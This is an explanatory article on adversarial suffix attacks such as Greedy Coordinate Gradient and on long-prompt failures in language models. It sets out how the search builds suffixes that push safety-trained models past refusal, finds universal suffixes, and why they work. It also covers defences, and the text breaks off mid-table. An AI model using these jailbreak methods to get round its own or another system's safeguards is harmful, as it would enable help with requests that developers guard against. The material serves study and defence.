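# Adversarial suffixes and extremely long prompts: how language models fail on them and how to test for it

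## How does a language model read a prompt, and what can go wrong?

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation of it one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that developers have trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse to help with serious harm.

Two kinds of prompt can make a language model fail. One kind ends in an adversarial suffix, a short string that an automated search has selected because it makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise have refused. The string is often gibberish to a human reader. The other kind is very long, such as a whole codebase or a conversation that has run for days, and the model starts to miss facts in it or drop instructions that it followed at the beginning.

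Both are easier to understand after following an ordinary prompt through the machine. A harmless one will do: "Which apples keep best through winter?"

### From the question to the first word of the answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens before the model reads it. The apple question is probably seven tokens (six words and the question mark), while the name of an obscure apple variety would be split into several. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1.33 tokens per word as a rule of thumb for English.

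The chat software then wraps the question in a chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens that separates the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's messages and the assistant's replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such markers as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure but no linguistic content. The apple question therefore reaches the model with the system prompt in front of it and a marker on either side. The text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, and the model's continuation from there is the answer.

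Templates differ between models. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists a different set of markers for each of three open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2's template has no system role, so the researchers ran its conversations without the safety-focused system prompt they gave the other two models.

A chat user controls only the text between the user markers. The end of that text is an advantageous position because only a few fixed tokens separate it from the model's answer.

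Inside the model, each token becomes a vector (a long list of numbers), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Part of each layer works on every token separately. The other part, in most layers of most models, is attention, which lets each token's vector take in information from the tokens before it. It works like this. From each token's vector the layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. Very roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what kind this token has to offer, and the value is the information itself. The layer compares the query at one position with the key of every token up to that position, which gives one score per token. It turns the scores into weights:

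weight of token j = exp(score j) ÷ [exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … + exp(score n)]

Then it multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to 1, and because the exponential of a number is never zero, even the token with the lowest score gets some weight.

The model computes the first token of its answer from the vector at the last position of the prompt, which is the end of the template. In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into that vector, so every earlier token can influence the first token of the answer. Most of these influences are tiny, but a token that the layers score highly can have a large one, wherever it is in the prompt.

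(Not every layer looks all the way back. Among the models that Belcak and colleagues describe, MiniMax M2.7 uses full attention throughout, but Gemma 4 31B mixes full-attention layers with layers that reach back only 1,024 tokens. In a model like Gemma the end of a long prompt is within reach of every layer when the answer begins, and the opening is within direct reach of only some.)

The last vector finally yields a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next. In the notation of *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced the best-known suffix attack, the probability of a whole answer is a product of such steps:

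p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Each token of the answer becomes part of the input for the tokens after it. An answer that opens with "Sure" therefore tends to continue very differently from one that opens with "I'm sorry", and anything that changes the first few tokens can change all the rest.

### How a model learns to refuse

After its first round of training, on a large amount of internet text, a language model will continue a dangerous question about as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further, for example on conversations in which the assistant declines harmful requests. The result is a safety-trained model, which research papers usually call an aligned model. When it receives a harmful request, it assigns most of the probability to the opening words of a refusal.

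The training makes compliance unlikely but does not remove the model's ability to comply. The 2023 paper describes such efforts as after-the-fact "repair" of models that can already produce harmful content.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) looked for the change by comparing a safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with its base model. It ranked every token in the vocabulary by how much the two models' probabilities for it differed on harmful questions, and kept the top 50 as "safety tokens". Any ranking has a top 50, so the list alone doesn't show that refusal depends on a handful of tokens. The paper takes that idea from earlier work, though the idea does fit the arithmetic above, where the first few tokens steer everything that follows.

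A prompt's format also affects whether a model refuses a harmful request. Developers put the training conversations into the chat template, so a model learns to refuse in that format and may refuse less reliably outside it. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested this on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, using models that had become less safe after knowledge distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The researchers removed the template's components in turn until only the bare request was left. Formatting made a substantial difference to how much safety the models had lost, so safety training relies partly on the template. However, no single component accounted for the loss, and some of the effects varied by model.

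A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, trying scenarios and cover stories until something worked. The suffix attack of 2023 used a search program instead, which left the request unchanged and chose only the tokens after it. Developers no longer rely on refusal alone. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 has separate safeguards that flag many queries about biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the system passes these queries to less capable models.

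### How much fits

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once, usually prompt and answer together. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, this limit covers the system prompt, every message so far, documents, images, and the definitions and results of any software tools the model has used. It also covers the answer and any reasoning that the model writes out before it.

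Leading models now have context windows of about a million tokens. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1 million each for Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Windows have grown quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a window of 200,000 tokens. The prompt can't use the whole window. For GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000. The difference, 128,000 tokens, is the length of the longest answer the model can give.

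Belcak and colleagues put *War and Peace* at about 566,000 English words and 753,000 tokens, which would fit in a million-token window. But the number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer. Anthropic's *Models overview* equates a million tokens with about 750,000 words for one Claude model and about 555,000 for another. On those rough figures, the novel would fit easily in the first model's million-token window but slightly exceed the second's. The operator of a service can also set a lower limit than the model's own, so a user may get less than the figure on the model's product page.

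### Two disturbances, four outcomes

An adversarial suffix takes up only a few dozen tokens in a context window that may hold a million, and it works because of which tokens it contains. Someone who wants the model to fail has to use computing time to search for the right string, so an ordinary user is very unlikely to type one by accident.

Belcak and colleagues trace long inputs to two everyday sources. One is large source material, such as a stack of financial reports. The other is work in many steps, where an agent (a model that acts through software tools in a loop) adds each command and its result to a growing history. Even without an attacker, the model's accuracy and recall decline as the token count rises, an effect known as context rot. Anthropic acknowledges this effect in its documentation.

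Long prompts and adversarial suffixes need different measures of failure. Long prompts occur in normal use, so a developer can measure what share of them the model fails on. Crafted suffixes will cause almost no failures in normal use, so that rate is of little use to a developer. It is more useful to measure how much effort an attacker needs to find a suffix that works. The two cases overlap somewhat, since an attacker can also make a prompt long on purpose.

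What happens when a disturbance succeeds also varies. Imagine a law firm with an assistant that answers questions about contracts, and a system prompt that tells it to cite a clause number for every claim. Four different things can go wrong:

- Unsafe compliance: the assistant helps with something that its developers trained it to refuse. Suffix attacks usually aim at this.
- A wrong answer: the contract sets a notice period of 90 days and the assistant answers 30.
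- A lost instruction: thirty documents into the conversation the answers are still correct, but the clause numbers have stopped.
- A stalled or costly system: the answer never arrives, or never ends, or arrives with a startling bill.

Longer prompts can make each token more expensive. When Belcak and colleagues measured three open models on rented hardware, each output token cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much at a context window size of 256,000 tokens as at 16,000. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, but doubles the rate for the entire request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens. The input alone therefore costs $2.70 for a prompt of 270,000 tokens and $5.60 for one of 280,000, without the discount for text stored from an earlier request.

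Distinguishing the four failures helps because a check for one will often miss the others. A reviewer can spot unsafe compliance by reading the answer, but has to know the contract to spot a wrong notice period. A system that has stalled completely never complies with a harmful request, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counted only unsafe answers.

### Failing gracefully

No system will handle every prompt correctly, so how it fails matters. A graceful failure is bounded, detected and reported, unlike a wrong or unsafe answer that nobody notices.

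Suppose someone uploads a 400-page building survey, too long for the system, and asks whether it mentions asbestos. The system reads only pages 1 to 210 and finds no mention of it. If the response states this and discloses that the rest was not read, the user knows to check the remaining pages. A confident "No, the survey does not mention asbestos" is a worse failure, even if it happens to be right, because the user has no way to tell that anything is missing.

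The model often can't detect missing text either, because it has only the tokens that reach it. If other software cut the survey at page 210 without noting the cut, the model receives what appears to be a complete 210-page survey, and the confident answer is consistent with that text. Graceful failure therefore depends on the whole system, including the code that prepares the prompt. For example, when the input alone exceeds Claude's context window, Anthropic's programming interface rejects the request with the error "prompt is too long", whereas a chat interface to the same model can drop the oldest text to make room for the new.

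By the same standard, a service fails gracefully if it stops a runaway answer at a fixed limit and reports that it did so, or if it blocks a suspicious request and tells the user. Wrong answers to a prompt that does fit are harder to detect and report. If the model receives every page of the survey but overlooks the one line about asbestos on page 312, the service hits no limit and returns no error, and the answer reads the same as if the line weren't there.

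## How is an adversarial suffix found?

An attacker finds an adversarial suffix with a search program. The program starts from an arbitrary string, tries changes to single tokens, and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its answer the way the attacker wants. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced a version of this search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

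GCG needs white-box access, meaning whoever runs it must have the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and be able to compute with them. Anyone can get this access to an open model such as Llama. Someone with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers, as an ordinary customer does.

### Why text looked hard to attack

By 2023, researchers had spent about ten years fooling image classifiers. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change every one of them by an amount too small to see. The attacker chooses the changes using the gradient, a list of how fast the model's error would rise if each number in the input went up slightly. One backward pass, a calculation that runs through the neural network's layers in reverse, produces the whole list. The attacker shifts every number a little in the direction that raises the error, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

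Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, because no token can be 98% "apple" and 2% something else. Inside the model, however, each token becomes a vector, and an attacker with the weights can change that vector slightly. The GCG paper found attacks of this sort fairly trivial to build. But the changed vector will typically match no token in the vocabulary, so nobody could type it into a chat window. An attacker who wants a typeable string has to choose tokens from a fixed list, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different suffixes of 20 tokens.

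A month before GCG appeared, it was still unclear whether this difficulty protected chatbots. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, against Vicuna, an open chatbot, and both mostly failed. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers built test cases that were known to have a solution. They fed huge numbers of short token strings, each followed by ordinary text, to GPT-2, a small older model, and recorded which rare outputs some string had produced. For example, the model nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but an unusual string before "Barack" can get it to print a closing bracket instead. They then tested whether the attacks could find a string with the same effect.

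ARCA solved 11.1% of these puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved only 30.6%. Their failures against Vicuna were therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was robust. When Carlini and colleagues attacked open models that also accept images by altering the image, they succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better text attack would work too.

### The parts that already existed

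Most of the techniques in GCG were several years old by then. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) had found a way to get useful gradients from text. They attacked a classifier that read news items letter by letter and sorted them into four topics.

Each letter is represented as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 whose position shows which letter it is. Replacing "d" with "P" changes the entry for "d" from 1 to 0 and the entry for "P" from 0 to 1. In practice the classifier only receives zeros and ones, but its arithmetic also works for values in between, so the gradient exists. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap at every position.

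Replacing "mood" with "mooP" in an item about the township of Soweto changed the classifier's label from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. When the attack could alter up to a tenth of the characters, it made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than nine items in ten.

Each of those attacks was tailored to one text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a single string that would work on any input. Their search lowered the average loss over batches of examples instead of the loss on one example, where the loss measures how far the model is from the behaviour the attacker wants. They barred the search from using words that express a sentiment, but it still found three words that cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed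 in front of them.

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) wanted to find out what language models had learned in training, not to attack them. They suspected that poorly worded manual prompts failed to reveal some of that knowledge. Their program inserted extra tokens into a prompt and improved them step by step. At each step it used the gradient to shortlist replacements for one token, ran the model on each candidate, and kept the one that did best. Wallace and colleagues had tested candidates in a similar way. The resulting prompts looked like nonsense, but with them the model RoBERTa classified film reviews correctly 91% of the time, against 85% with a prompt written by a person.

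GCG changes little in this recipe, so it is odd that nobody had used it to break a chatbot earlier. The GCG paper suggests this may be because earlier attackers worked on classifiers. Fooling a classifier with junk text proves little, so they focused on keeping the altered text natural. Junk text that breaks a safety-trained chatbot does reveal a failure, because no such text should make the chatbot help with serious harm.

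### What the search aims for

GCG combines a target, a loss and a search. For example, an assistant for gardeners might decline every other subject, including a user's request for a limerick about trains. The target would then be only the opening of an answer, such as "Sure, here is a limerick about trains", and not the limerick itself.

A complete answer would be a poor target because thousands of limericks would satisfy the request, and the model may assign a very low probability to any particular one. The opening is enough because the first tokens of an answer steer the rest, which Carlini and colleagues had already relied on in their attacks. The target repeats the request because "Sure" alone could begin an answer to something else. For example, a suffix that amounted to "never mind, tell me a joke" would also make "Sure" more likely, but the model would then tell a joke instead of writing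 the limerick.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to this opening:

loss = −log p(target | prompt) = −log p(token 1 | prompt) − log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) − …

Here the prompt is everything the model reads, including the system prompt and the chat template, but the search may change only the suffix. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to produce the target, 4.61 if the probability is 1% (using natural logarithms), and higher still for less likely targets. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, which is easier to compute with. The loss doesn't reward suffixes for making sense, so the search tends to produce gibberish.

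The loss doesn't reward a good answer either. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, note that a cautious hedge and a complete harmful answer can have exactly the same loss if they begin alike. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, many suffixes got an affirmative opening followed by evasive text, and a standard automated judge counted only 30% of GCG's attempts as successes. They were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to look for this weakness. But two earlier papers they cite reported the same mismatch, and it follows directly from the formula.

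### One step of the search

With 50,000 tokens to choose from and 20 positions to fill, there are about a million ways to change a single token. Running the model on all of them would find the best swap, but doing so at each of the hundreds of steps in the search would take far too much computation. GCG computes the gradient once per step to estimate roughly how each swap would change the loss. It shortlists the most promising tokens at every position and draws a random sample of swaps from the shortlists. Then it runs the model on each sampled swap to get the exact loss and keeps the swap with the lowest loss for the next step. The method is called "greedy" because it takes the best immediate gain and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time.

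A toy example shows why the exact check is necessary. Suppose the prompt is the question about apples that keep through winter, followed by a suffix of two tokens, each chosen from four words: map, tea, sun and owl. The search looks for a suffix that makes the model open its answer with "Good morning", a harmless target but an unlikely reply to a question about apples. All the numbers are invented.

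The suffix starts as "map map". The model gives "Good" a probability of 0.02 and "morning" a probability of 0.5 after "Good", so the target's probability is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 and the loss is 4.61. Each of the two positions has three possible swaps. For the first position, the gradient predicts that the loss will change by −2.5 with "sun", −0.4 with "tea" and +0.3 with "owl". For the second, it predicts −1.9 with "tea", −1.1 with "owl" and −0.2 with "sun". The search shortlists the best two swaps for each position and runs the model on all of them, since there are only four.

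| New suffix | Loss the gradient predicts | Actual probability of "Good morning" | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun map | 2.11 | 0.006 | 5.12 |
| map tea | 2.71 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| map owl | 3.51 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| tea map | 4.21 | 0.015 | 4.20 |

The gradient ranked "sun map" first, but that swap would have made the greeting less likely than before. The best swap tested is "map owl", which the gradient ranked third, so the next step begins from it. The shortlist can also leave out the best swap. If "map sun" would have raised the probability to 0.2, the search missed a better swap than "map owl", because its predicted gain was so small that it was never run through the model.

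The gradient goes wrong because it measures the slope of the loss at the current token's vector. A slope predicts well over a tiny distance, but a swap jumps to another token's vector, which may be far away, and the loss can curve in between. *TAO-Attack* (2026) illustrates another way that distance distorts the ranking: a token can get a high score simply because its vector is far away, even if another token lies more nearly in the direction that lowers the loss.

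*ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding what a model's internal features respond to, identifies the assumption behind GCG that the gradient predicts how a token swap will change the loss. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing the gradient's ranking of shortlisted tokens with their ranking by actual change in loss. Agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means perfect. Adding a penalty for distant tokens raised it to 0.285, which supports the explanation based on distance, but the predictions were still poor. The test covered only shortlisted tokens, so the gradient may be better at ruling out hopeless tokens than at ranking promising ones.

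GCG works even though the gradient is a poor guide, because it makes the final choice by comparing the candidates' exact losses. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by replacing the gradient with a prediction that takes less compute, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Most of GCG's compute goes to checking candidates. Li and colleagues put the standard search at about 256,000 evaluations of the model for each harmful request, about 6% of them on strings it had already tried.

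### One suffix for many requests

A suffix that took 256,000 evaluations and unlocks one request isn't much of a tool. GCG can also look for a universal suffix, one that works on many requests, and it does so by adding losses up:

total loss(suffix) = loss(request 1 + suffix) + loss(request 2 + suffix) + … + loss(request m + suffix)

Each request has its own target, "Sure, here is" followed by that request, but all the requests share one suffix. Because the search minimises the sum of the losses on all the requests, it tends to keep swaps that make the model more compliant in general, which lower most of the losses at once. A swap that only suits the wording of request 1 lowers one loss and may raise the others. The GCG researchers got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

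The same sum can run over several models, in the hope that a suffix that works on all of them doesn't depend on the quirks of one. The gradients can be added directly only if the models share a tokenizer. Otherwise, entry 4,017 of one gradient and entry 4,017 of another refer to different pieces of text.

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breadth Beats Depth*, however, that averaging the losses (which is equivalent to summing them) can put too much weight on the requests that are easiest to unlock. Suppose three requests have losses of 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2. One swap would lower the two easy requests to 0.3 each and leave the hard one at 4, for an average of 1.53. Another would lower only the hard request, to 2.8, for an average of 1.6. The search picks the first swap because its average is lower, and the model still refuses the hard request.

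### What GCG achieved in 2023

The researchers tested GCG on two open chat models of that year, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, using AdvBench, a collection of harmful material they had put together. In the stricter test, the model had to output an exact string, 16 tokens long on average, and the search generated the whole user message. In the other tests, the search added a suffix to a harmful request, and an attempt counted as a success if the model made a reasonable effort to comply. They searched for a universal suffix using 25 requests, then tested it on 100 new ones. AutoPrompt and GCG used the same number of model runs per step. The figures are percentages of successful attempts.

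| Test | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 25 | 88 | 3 | 57 |
| One suffix per request | 95 | 99 | 45 | 56 |
| Universal suffix, new requests | 98 | 98 | 35 | 84 |

GCG drew attention for succeeding on 99 of 100 harmful requests on Vicuna, but AutoPrompt succeeded on 95, which suggests that Vicuna was simply easy to attack. The two methods differ more when the model has to produce an exact string, where GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%. Two other earlier methods, GBDA and PEZ, produced none of the strings on either model. According to the GCG paper, the main difference between GCG and AutoPrompt is that AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests candidates from all positions. This difference apparently accounts for most of the gap in their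 results.

In the Llama 2 column, the shared suffix surprisingly did far better than suffixes made for a single request, although it was tested on requests that the search had never used. Perhaps a swap has to do something more general to help with 25 requests at once, though these figures alone can't establish that. Some universal suffixes also worked on commercial models to which the researchers had only black-box access.

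### What came after

*Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 methods derived from GCG. Many are faster versions of the same method. Li and colleagues cut the number of evaluations from 256,000 to 32,000, and *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) aims to reduce the time spent on exact checks, which take up most of the running time.

Gradient-free searches change the text by trial and error and keep whatever scores better, and some don't need the model's weights. One of these, the method of Wu and colleagues, uses only the model's replies and rewords the request instead of adding a suffix.

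Other methods search for readable text. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) did this for classifiers before GCG existed, to show that such attacks could be harder to detect than the earlier nonsense strings. AutoDAN appeared soon after GCG and produces fluent prompts with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the best candidates from each round.

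Other methods, such as AdvPrompter, train a language model to write the adversarial text, so much of the effort goes into training that model.

More recently, in *Claudini*, AI agents rewrote existing search algorithms, mostly by recombining known parts and tuning them, and the new versions beat every earlier method in the comparison.

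## Why does a meaningless string change what the model does?

An adversarial suffix sits between the request and the closing tokens of the chat template, just before the answer begins. Researchers have offered three explanations of why it works. One is that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, so an attacker has little to overcome. Another is that the template's last tokens take in more information from the suffix and less from the request. The third is that the suffix moves the model's internal activity away from a pattern that accompanies refusal. These explanations concern different stages of the same computation, so they can all be true.

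### Safety training mostly changes the opening

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied how safety-trained models refuse, using the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

They then tested the base versions of both models, which had no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests on its own, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way rarely go on to help.

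Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely. To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues gave a safety-trained model and its base model the same harmful answers, token by token, and measured how much their predictions differed at each position:

difference at position k = sum over all tokens of p_safe(token) × log [p_safe(token) ÷ p_base(token)]

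This quantity is called the KL divergence. It is 0 when the two models assign identical probabilities. If there were only two possible tokens, and the safety-trained model gave them 95% and 5% where the base model gave 50% and 50%, it would be 0.49. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Several tokens into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted much the same text as the base model, which had never learned to refuse.

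Qi and colleagues trace this to how developers train models. People who write example answers don't write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal, because nobody talks like that. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own answers. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, training has almost no chance to penalise what would follow a harmful opening.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The whole answer then has probability 0 × 1 = 0, so the model looks safe. But if anything supplies the first token, the model will produce the rest with certainty.

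Some interfaces let a user write the start of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. An attacker who controls only the prompt can't do this, but GCG approximates it by searching for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin with "Sure, here is".

If shallow training is the weakness, deeper training should help. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 harmful requests and ordinary harmless instructions. In half of the safety training, the refusal came immediately, and in the other half it came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The model stayed about as useful as before. The figures below are the percentages of attacks that succeeded.

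| Attack | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |

Prefilling almost stopped working, which supports the explanation. But GCG lost only about half of its successes on the HEx-PHI requests and about 70% on the AdvBench ones. If a suffix worked only by getting the model to begin with an affirmative opening, a model that can recover from 40 tokens of a harmful answer should have resisted it much better.

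(Later methods go deeper. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers ordered the training in stages and compared the result with a standard method on three models. Staged training suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100.)

### The refusal forms in the template

The few tokens that follow the user's text strongly affect whether a model refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) sent harmful requests from AdvBench to three open models with and without these tokens. Llama 3 8B refused 96.0% of the requests with the tokens and 58.9% without them. The rate fell from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B.

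They also compared the model's activations (the vectors inside the network) at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. For harmful requests that the model wrongly answered, the activations at the end of the request still resembled those for harmful requests that it refused, but at the end of the template they resembled those for harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. So the model seems to represent harm by the end of the request and to turn this into a refusal, or fail to, over the template tokens. A suffix sits between the harmful words and those template tokens.

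The template tokens are informative even when they are out of place. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the activations there. Those activations separated harmful from harmless answers much more clearly than the activations at the answer's own tokens did, and the separation grew as the answer got longer. So a model deep into a harmful answer can still have a clear internal signal of harm that doesn't stop it.

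### The suffix crowds out the request

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced what happens at the template tokens when a suffix is present, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They ran GCG separately on each of 300 requests and kept some of the strings from partway through each search, for a total of 1,200 suffixes. They combined these with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts, and used an automated classifier to grade the answers.

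Each suffix came from a search on a single request, but most worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues wanted to know what the strong ones had in common.

Information passes from one token to another only through attention, so the researchers could block attention between chosen tokens and observe the effect. Setting a token's attention score to minus infinity makes its weight exactly zero. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, blocking the first token changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. In 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers blocked the template tokens' attention to the suffix in every layer.

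Nearly all of the attacks then failed. This is partly expected, because the template tokens are processed almost as if the suffix weren't there, and the model normally refuses the bare request. It is more informative that the attacks failed even though the answer's tokens could still attend to the suffix directly. When the researchers blocked that direct attention instead, the attacks failed only occasionally.

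A suffix does more than make the model begin its answer with "Sure", the opening that the search optimizes for. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test with an affirmative opening already written into the answer, so that blocking the route could not make attacks fail just by removing that opening. For most suffixes, blocking the route still made more than 60% of the successful attacks fail. GCG suffixes also made prefilling more effective than a row of exclamation marks in the same place did. The suffix's additional effect would help explain why deeper training stopped prefilling but only weakened GCG.

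For the reverse experiment, the researchers made 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failure and one success on the same request. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, without changing the failed prompt. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Also copying the outputs for the first few tokens of the answer raised the success rate only slightly further.

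To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that an attention output is a sum, with one term from each token. They defined the dominance of the suffix in a layer as

dominance of suffix = (suffix's contribution · total output) ÷ (total output · total output)

The dot means multiplying matching entries of two vectors and adding the results. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) to the last template token and everything else contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0). The suffix's dominance is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) ÷ (4 × 4 + 0 × 0) = 0.75, and everything else has 0.25. The shares always add up to 1, so raising the suffix's share lowers the share of everything else.

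On 30 harmful requests, the researchers compared GCG suffixes with five other endings: random text, an irrelevant fact, a formatting instruction, an insistent demand to begin with something harmless such as a greeting, and a handwritten jailbreak. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the others, including the handwritten jailbreak. In some layers, the suffix accounted for nearly all of the attention output, and the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared.

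Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to be more universal, meaning that they unlocked a larger share of requests. Across 350 suffixes, the correlation between universality and dominance in one of the later middle layers was 0.55, and a smaller test on Qwen2.5 1.5B gave 0.62. These correlations are moderate, so something else must matter too. But the pattern held even among attacks that the model had refused, so high dominance isn't just a side effect of success.

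Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested the relationship by changing the search to favour suffixes that draw more attention from the template tokens. The average suffix became more universal. It got the model to comply with 21% of requests instead of 11% on Gemma 2, 9% instead of 2% on Llama 3.1 8B, and 39% instead of 35% on Qwen2.5.

They also tried the opposite as a defence. While the model runs, their method finds the 1% of contributions from the user's text to the template tokens with the highest attention weights, and shrinks each to a tenth of its size. This works without retraining the model or identifying which tokens belong to a suffix. On 1,500 GCG prompts per model, attack success fell from 60% to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by about two percentage points at most.

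The researchers chose the prompts so that 60% of them would work, which means the 60% is not a natural success rate. They also collected these prompts before applying the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for a suffix that spreads its influence over more of the contributions, and this experiment doesn't measure how well the defence would work against such a suffix.

### A direction for refusal

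Dominance measures how much the suffix contributes, but not what the contribution does. For that, researchers use the refusal direction, which is the difference between two averages:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Both averages come from the last token of the prompt, in the layer whose direction changes the model's behaviour most effectively. Subtracting this direction from the activations while the model is running makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and if the direction is added instead, the model starts to refuse harmless ones.

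Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used the refusal direction to study why some suffixes work on requests for which nobody optimised them. They defined three quantities:

- Refusal connectivity is how far the activation of the bare request points along the refusal direction.
- Suffix push is how much of this the suffix takes away.
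- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Here, the first entry measures distance along the refusal direction and the second measures everything else. A request has the activation (5, 2), and adding a suffix changes it to (1, 6). The request's refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 5 − 1 = 4, and the orthogonal shift is 6 − 2 = 4.

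The study covered four open models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers ran GCG from 100 different random starts, which made 10,000 suffixes per model. They tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 attempts per model. Another language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and in a check on 2,000 answers it agreed with a human 98.65% of the time.

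The researchers then fitted a regression to predict success from all three quantities at once. In the table, a positive number means a higher value of that quantity goes with more success.

| | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
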